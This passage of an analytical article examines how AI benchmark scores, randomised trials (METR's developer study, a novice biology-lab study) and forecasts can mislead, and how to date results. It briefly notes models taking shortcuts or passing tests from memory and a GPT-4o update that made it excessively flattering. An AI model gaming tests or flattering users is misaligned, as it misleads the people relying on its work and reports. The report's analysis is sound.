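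Fresh tasks are a better check, because a model cannot have memorised a fix written after its training. Chen and colleagues ran only one model on their 110 new tasks, which is enough to test for memorisation but not to measure progress. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on tasks newer than all of them.

Private tasks work similarly while they stay private. Scores rose sharply on the Remote Labor Index and on METR's time-horizon tasks, most of which are private, so recall of published answers can't explain much of that progress. But keeping tasks private doesn't stop models from taking shortcuts or improve weak tests. The Remote Labor Index partly avoids those problems by having people compare the AI's work with a professional's.

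### When a score stops being a lower bound

Whether an imperfect score is still a lower bound depends on which errors are more common. Call a pass false if the model could not have done the task properly, and a failure false if it could have. Then

score − ability = (false passes − false failures) / number of tasks

where ability is the share of tasks the model could do properly. The score stops being a lower bound when false passes outnumber false failures. A remembered answer is a false pass only if the model would otherwise have been unable to do the task.

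Suppose a model can properly fix 430 of 500 bugs, or 86%. Strict tests reject 60 of its good fixes, and it passes 30 other tasks from memory or because the tests are weak. It scores 400 out of 500, or 80%, which is still a lower bound on its ability. A second model is equally skilled but remembers enough hidden requirements to get 55 of those 60 good fixes accepted. It scores 455, or 91%, which is 11 points higher than the first model's score and five points above what either model can properly fix.

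High scores can overstate ability more easily than low ones, because they leave few false failures to offset false passes. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so if more than 15 of its 485 passes (about 3%) are false, its 97% score overstates its ability. A model that scores 60% has failed 200 tasks, so it could have many more false passes before its score became too high.

Whether 97% is a lower bound also depends on what counts as doing a task properly. If it means passing these tests in this set-up, 97% is a lower bound almost by definition. If it means fixing similar bugs in unfamiliar private code, 97% could be too high even if only a few per cent of the passes depended on memory. If it means writing code that maintainers would accept at the first attempt, METR's results show that the scores of all five models it studied were too high, by much more than a few points.

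## Two randomised trials with people: programming and laboratory biology

Even an accurate benchmark score does not show whether AI helps people do their work. Researchers can measure that with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. In one trial from 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. In another from the same year, novices in a biology laboratory were no more likely to complete a core set of tasks with AI. People still cite both results, although AI companies have since released several generations of better models.

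### Why trials with people age faster

Testers can rerun an automated benchmark on a new model within days or weeks, but a new trial needs new participants, because people who have already practised the tasks are no longer novices. Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that a team of four spent more than a year on it, including the time to design tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, though he considers skilled staff harder to find than money. AI companies launched four frontier models while the trial was running.

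Researchers also have to decide whether to update the AI tools during a trial. If they don't, the tools are out of date by the end, and if they do, the result is an average over different models. The analysis then takes more time. METR's staff labelled 143 hours of programmers' screen recordings by hand, and the biology team published six months after its last session. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a trial can take two years or longer, by which time the model may no longer be available. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model that was 21 months old.

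### METR's 2025 trial of programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

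METR measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%), so the developers were slower with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks on which METR allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, that is equivalent to believing it took 48 minutes when it took 71. Outside experts were even further off. On average, economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

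Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked information about the projects' unwritten conventions. Better models could reduce the last two problems, and perhaps the difficulty with large projects.

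It is less clear how much elicitation mattered. The developers used few tokens, and only 44% had used Cursor before, although those who had were slowed by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues wrote that better prompting, scaffolds or fine-tuning might have produced a speedup even with the same models. They also warned that the result did not rule out a speedup from future models in this setting.

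### The February 2026 update

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with the latest tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the estimates in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
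| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither estimate establishes a speedup on its own. The evidence that something changed is stronger. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it was 0.82, compared with 1.19 for the whole group in the 2025 trial:

0.82 / 1.19 ≈ 0.69

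Relative to working without AI, the time tasks took with AI was about 31% lower in the second estimate than in the first. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 5% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the second estimate doesn't include six of the original 16 developers and the tasks were different.

METR (2026) considers the follow-up unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks for which METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

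Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the other six, so it would cut the total from 10 hours to 8, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves three of those four out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks take 6.5 hours with AI instead of 7, and the measured saving is only 7%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup. This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. In the 2025 trial they were badly wrong about its average effect, and if they are equally wrong about individual tasks, the tasks missing from the data may not have had unusually large gains. Lower pay may also have put some people off, since METR cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one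 task took.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. That seems right. The update is a good reason to stop using the 19% slowdown to describe current tools, but it does not provide a replacement figure.

### Measurements since then

METR proposed several new designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. METR's *Notes* page, which covers its less formal research, listed no new developer trial as of 16 November 2026. The later evidence comes from surveys and company records.

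Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

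Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the rise in researchers' total output from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output would have risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. The estimate would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, as it seems to have done in the 2025 trial. Kwa's central guess is a factor of 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his analysis.

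Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became the bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. This was not a randomised trial, so other differences between early and late adopters could have affected the results.

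All three sources suggest that coding is faster than in early 2025, but none shows how much METR's original developers would gain today on projects they know well.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work, out of concern that it might help untrained people make a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

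The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

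So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results lean towards a benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). These P-values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit; two-sided tests would roughly double them. The comparison among the 128 also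 excludes people who dropped out, so randomisation no longer fully protects it against differences between the groups.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one.

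The trial also measured how well beginners used AI, and the models may have been able to help them far more than they did. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to get help. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while AISI's main experiment on computing budgets allowed at least 5 million for a single attempt at a task. But participants who used AI more were not more successful in cell culture, so telling people to use it more might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

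The type of task also mattered. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the trial with another 2026 study, in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Experts had expected a much larger effect in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. After learning the results, respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Nobody has yet reported such a repeat, and the respondents may have relied too heavily on one small trial when revising their forecasts.

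### How the dates went missing

| Trial | Main models and their release dates | Testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| METR's follow-up | The latest tools at the time | From August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Biology trial | Models up to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | February 2026 |

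Participants in the biology trial had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the result mostly reflects older models.

METR published its 2025 trial only weeks after testing ended, which is very fast for a trial. Most of the confusion about its age comes from later accounts. The title of METR's paper specifies "Early-2025 AI", but *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (October 2026) reports that developers took 19% longer "with AI" without naming the tools or giving their date. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) calls the slowdown "more recent evidence". The result was more recent than the trials it is compared with there, but already a year old.

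In the same month, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) presented the finding as news about "current" AI tools. The headline, which translates as "Coding with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%", also gets the arithmetic slightly wrong, because developers who take 19% longer do about 16% less per hour (1 − 1/1.19).

Readers misread the follow-up in both directions. METR described its result for returning developers as a "speedup of -18%", meaning tasks took 18% less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an August review, stated that the update left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", an apparent misreading of the minus sign as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that made the opposite mistake by announcing an 18% productivity boost, although METR had said the data were too unreliable to support that claim.

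A few words are enough to avoid the problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) attributes the slowdown to "the tools available to them", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* keeps the phrase "mid-2025 LLMs" when it cites the biology trial. The March version of Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026) gave the 19% figure without a date. The October version corrects this by calling it an "early-2025" result and mentioning the later estimates.

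### Real usefulness and newer models

Such trials are useful because other evidence can be badly wrong about how much AI helps people. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by 39 percentage points. In biology, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices who could use it were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Righetti calls randomised trials "first among equals" and suggests running them about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. He argues that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants.

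The case against applying the results to newer models is just as strong. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier AI. A participant in the programming trial wrote in the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they found it plausible that AI had slowed them down at the start of the trial, but much harder to believe of the models available a few months later.

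These views are compatible. The trials are the best evidence of how the AI tools of 2025 affected the participants, and a slowdown or null result with those tools does not set an upper limit on what newer ones can do. But higher benchmark scores do not prove that the same trial would now show a benefit, because scores were already high in 2025 and participants did not benefit as expected.

The results for people working without AI should stay valid longer than the AI-assisted results, since they don't depend on any model. Before the biology trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do with the internet alone. The internet-only group's 6.6% success rate gives later researchers a baseline for planning, although they would still need a new control group for a fair comparison. In programming, control groups are becoming harder to recruit as fewer developers agree to work without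 AI.

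## Forecasts made from benchmark scores

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a published score and assume a rate of improvement. If the score understates what AI can already do, the whole forecast is too low. Forecasters have often made this error since 2021, although some well-known forecasts for 2025 were too high.

### How old and capped scores affect a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts from a level of ability H₀, such as a time horizon, and expects it to double every d months. The forecast for t months ahead is

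H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the starting score is L months old but the forecaster treats it as current, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2^(L/d). In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, starting from a six-month-old score makes the forecast too low by a factor of

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

Academic papers are often further behind. Gabashvili found that the newest model in a typical paper was 474 days old at publication. Even if that model was the best available when it came out, a forecast that starts from its score would be too low by a factor of about ten.

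The error from assuming the wrong doubling time grows with the length of the forecast, while the error from an old starting score stays at a factor of 2.4. Over a year, ability grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every 8 months and 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A forecaster who assumes the slower rate when the faster one is right will be too low by a factor of 2.1 after one year and 4.3 after two. One who also starts from an old score will be too low by a factor of five after a year, because the two errors multiply.

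A token cap can lower a forecast's starting point as much as an old score does. On AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, a larger token budget lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, which equals about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

### Forecasts that were too low

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. The first two rows of the table come from Steinhardt (2022), *AI forecasting one year in*. The third comes from METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, and the last from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

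| Question | Date of forecast | Central forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | August to September 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), June 2022 | August to September 2021 | 57.1% | 68% |
| Longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week by November |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

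The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but models reached that level three years early. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, which made the miss look as large as possible. Progress was somewhat slower than expected, however, on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

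The contest's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which may have made them look overconfident. Steinhardt therefore also cites a forecast without that limit, which he had bought from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record. The team gave models only about a one-in-four chance of beating 50.3% by 2026.

A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with an excellent record) gave the outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so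 they were not pessimistic about all technology.

In the 2026 survey, the experts started from an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That nearly matched the experts' median forecast for the end of the year and exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours. METR's November results make it very likely that models have since passed the experts' forecast too.

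The experts' growth rate was also out of date. Their median forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had published in 2025. By January 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days. The median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. The two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen to nearly three years after the end of the year.

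### One forecast revised in both directions

Cotra's time-horizon forecast shows how hard it is to correct for an outdated score. When she made it in January, the longest horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, with a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 (80th percentile).

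Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote again on Planned Obsolescence that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that AI's time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

If the working week Faisal reported in November means 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, though the outcome was just inside her range. Her March guess would be too high by a factor of at least 2.5, unless METR reports a much longer horizon before the year ends. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between. Still, she made her fourfold revision in response to a single estimate with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is weak evidence for so large a change.

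Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks and checked them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20% each, so she expected about five successes by the end of the year. By mid-August, models had managed about four, counting two that she considered ambiguous or only probable. They had got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad but were nowhere near organising a wedding. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

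### Revised doubling times for cybersecurity

Researchers have published very different growth rates for the same field. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes the June 2025 estimate in the table, which Jack Payne and Sean Peters are extending. The last two estimates come from Lyptus Research, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

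| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 (since late 2024) | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 (since 2019) | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 (since 2024) | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different periods covered. Lyptus's two estimates use the same method, but the one that starts in 2019 includes years of slower growth. The estimates that cover mainly recent models are all about five to six months, except AISI's November estimate.

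By the time AISI published its internal February estimate in May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of faster growth. No single earlier model had determined the estimate, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of them. That check shows that the estimate described past models well, but not that the next models would follow the same trend.

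The opposite mistake is to assume that a fast trend must soon slow down. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months. Its best guess was that this would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the computing they used for reinforcement learning and could not do so for much longer. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived by then, though it still could in 2027.

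### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. The record was about 72% when the project made the forecast, so the score rose by about 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13 or so.

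How far the forecast missed depends on which test set-ups are counted. The LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* lists Opus 4.1 at 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% in September, apparently because it counts set-ups that spent more computing on each task. On those scores, the forecast was about five points too high in August. A forecast should therefore state the set-up as well as the benchmark, or forecasters can argue afterwards about whether it came true.

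The AI Futures Project estimated that, across all its numerical predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's April 2025 model but 0.66 times the pace on the graph it published. The two ratios differ because the graph contained an error. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

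These misses look smaller when measured in time. The SWE-bench Verified record had passed 85% by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so the forecast was at most about eight months early. Memorized fixes may have helped the later models, but that doesn't change the size of the miss, because the forecast was of the score rather than programming ability.

### A survey with errors in both directions

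The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
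|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and nearly right on the other two. The forecasters' 80% intervals were reasonable, containing the outcome 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

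OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model was something like a natural experiment on how outdated baselines affect forecasts. The model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24% within weeks of the benchmark's release. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The newer score greatly improved the forecasts, though people seem to have overreacted slightly to such a large jump.

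The survey's revenue question makes it possible to separate a stale start from a wrong growth rate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The total error, a factor of 1.9, is the product of the two parts:

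(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

The forecast started from an outdated figure and underestimated growth, implying that revenue would rise 3.4 times when it rose 4.75 times. The two errors mattered about equally.

Some of the outcomes are only floors, so a forecast can look too high because nobody tested the best model. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI and the final 40.7% from Epoch AI, a gain of 17 points. Epoch AI's own best measurement of o3 was 18.7%, which would make the gain 22 points.

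### Slower scores and slower progress

Scores rise more slowly on a nearly solved benchmark even when ability improves at a steady rate. In the earlier example, where each model gained five ECI points over the one before, the last three models scored 85%, 94% and 98%. On an equally steep test that is 25 ECI points harder, the same models would score 3%, 8% and 20%, and their progress would seem to be speeding up. Extending either trend will give a wrong forecast for the next year.

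The record score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly to about 80% by February 2026, and it was reasonable to ask whether faulty tasks were preventing higher scores. Epoch AI doubted it, partly because the models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks. Within about two months the record was 93.9%. Before concluding that progress has slowed, a forecaster can check whether different models fail different tasks. If they do, the highest achievable score is above the best single model's score.

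### Solved benchmarks and unsolved jobs

Forecasters make a different error when they predict a benchmark score correctly and then assume that AI can do the corresponding job. On RE-Bench, where a strong human solution scores 1, the best model scored 1.13, almost exactly what the survey predicted. That score does not show that AI can automate AI research because, as Epoch AI points out, the benchmark's tasks give clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

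The error can be very large. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implies time horizons at 80% reliability more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. He also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or extensions of METR's chart predicted. If so, the gap keeps widening, and dividing a benchmark forecast by a fixed number won't turn it into a forecast about work. His comparison mixes different kinds of tasks, so the trend in the gap is uncertain too.

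Real-world effects do not always arrive later than people expect. The 2025 respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of forecasts on the platform Metaculus found that people had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated other indicators, though they overestimated economic ones less. The 2025 respondents underestimated revenue instead, so forecasters cannot safely correct for either error in advance.

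### Testing the remedies

Forecasting a model's ability instead of its raw score removes the distortion near 0% and 100%. On a logistic curve, ability is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Steinhardt's forecasters expected the MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, a gain 13% as large as the actual one in percentage points. In log odds, they expected a gain of 0.67 and the actual gain was 2.61, so they predicted 26% of the improvement. The change of scale doubles the share of the improvement they predicted, but it would not have prevented the miss.

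The rate of progress on an ability scale can also change. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in early 2024. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR report on Anthropic. The report found that progress on the company's internal version of the index was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted about half of the gain.

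Forecasters can also easily correct for saturation twice. In January, Cotra forecast that the top ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. A score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, but she lowered her FrontierMath forecast to about 80% because progress slows near the top. The index's curve already includes that slowdown, so a further reduction makes sense only if something else, such as faulty problems, holds scores down.

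Time horizons measure ability less reliably for very long tasks. Cotra suggests that most projects lasting months are collections of shorter ones, so a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects with little extra ability, and its horizon would then rise sharply. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, because a team can split up such projects.

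Averaging forecasts across several benchmarks helps when they miss in different directions. For the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10.1 points. The average of the four forecasts was 62.5%, which was 6.6 points below the average outcome of 69.1%. This gap was smaller because the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified partly offset the underestimates on the others. Averaging would have helped much less in the 2022 tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on all four AI questions.

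The last remedy is to state a range of starting points. The table does this for METR's early 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6. It shows the 50% horizon forecast for November, nine months later, from each end of the estimate's interval and with three doubling times that METR had already published.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 13 hours | 23 hours | 45 hours |
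| 12 hours | 29 hours | 51 hours | 101 hours |
| 66 hours | 161 hours | 281 hours | 557 hours |

The reported outcome, about 40 hours, falls well inside this range and close to the forecast that uses the middle value for both. One success is weak evidence for the method, especially when almost any plausible result would have fallen inside such a wide range. The corners are also less likely than the middle, because each requires both values to be extreme.

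For a forecast of a year or less, longer test tasks would help more than a better estimate of the trend. In the table, uncertainty about the starting point changes the nine-month forecast by a factor of 12, while the choice of doubling time changes it by a factor of 3.5. The doubling time becomes the larger source of uncertainty only after about 18 months.

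## How to date and read a reported result

A doctor, journalist or official who cites a score can misread it just as a forecaster can. They can avoid most mistakes by checking the dates, the model, the settings, the test itself and any newer results.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary 2026 paper that is useful for practice. In it, researchers tested GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt, no tools and no web search, and concluded that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news story shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". To add some details, suppose the paper appeared in March 2026 and reported tests from September 2025. The model diagnosed 104 of 200 written cases correctly (52%), and physicians got 160 of the same 200 right (80%).

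### Four dates

A reader needs the dates of the model's release, the test, the publication and the reading. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, so the model was 14 months old at the test and 20 months old at publication. If someone reads the paper in December 2026, the model will be 29 months old. The researchers' choice of model accounts for the first 14 months, writing and review for the next six, and the reader's delay for the last nine.

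If a paper omits the test date, a reader can still narrow it to the period between the model's release and the paper's publication, because nobody outside the developer can normally test a model before its release. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, uses this reasoning to rule out model versions. For example, a study published in September 2023 can't have used the GPT-4 version that OpenAI released that November. Without a test date, the diagnosis study could have taken place at any time in a 20-month window. GPT-4o mini was a new budget model at the start of that window and far behind the best models by the end.

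### The exact model

One name can cover several models. Zhang criticised a review that pooled studies of "GPT-4" in mental health care, arguing that the pooled figure did not describe any system a clinician could use. Zhang lists three dated versions of GPT-4 from 2023 alone, and notes that "ChatGPT" might mean GPT-4o in any study done after May 2024, when OpenAI added it to the free service. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that the figure was an average over several related models, and noted that they had recorded the version and test date wherever the original studies gave them.

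An update can change a model's score without changing what the model can do. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared GPT-4's answers in March and June 2023 and found large changes on several tasks. Zhang reports that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* responded to an early version of the study, which tested the models only on prime numbers. The March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". On such a test, always answering "prime" scores 100% and always answering "composite" scores 0%, though neither requires telling primes from composites. If half the numbers were composite, both would score 50%. The post concludes that the model's behaviour had changed but the study had not shown any loss of ability.

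How researchers accessed the model also matters. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* notes that an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering affected ChatGPT users but never users of OpenAI's programming interface (API). The same paper reports different scores for the July and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5.

Careful authors therefore record the full version identifier and the dates of access. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* does this for all six models it used. It also publishes the prompts, so other researchers can try them on another model if a developer changes or withdraws one of the six. Their results may differ, because the choice of model affected some of the measurements.

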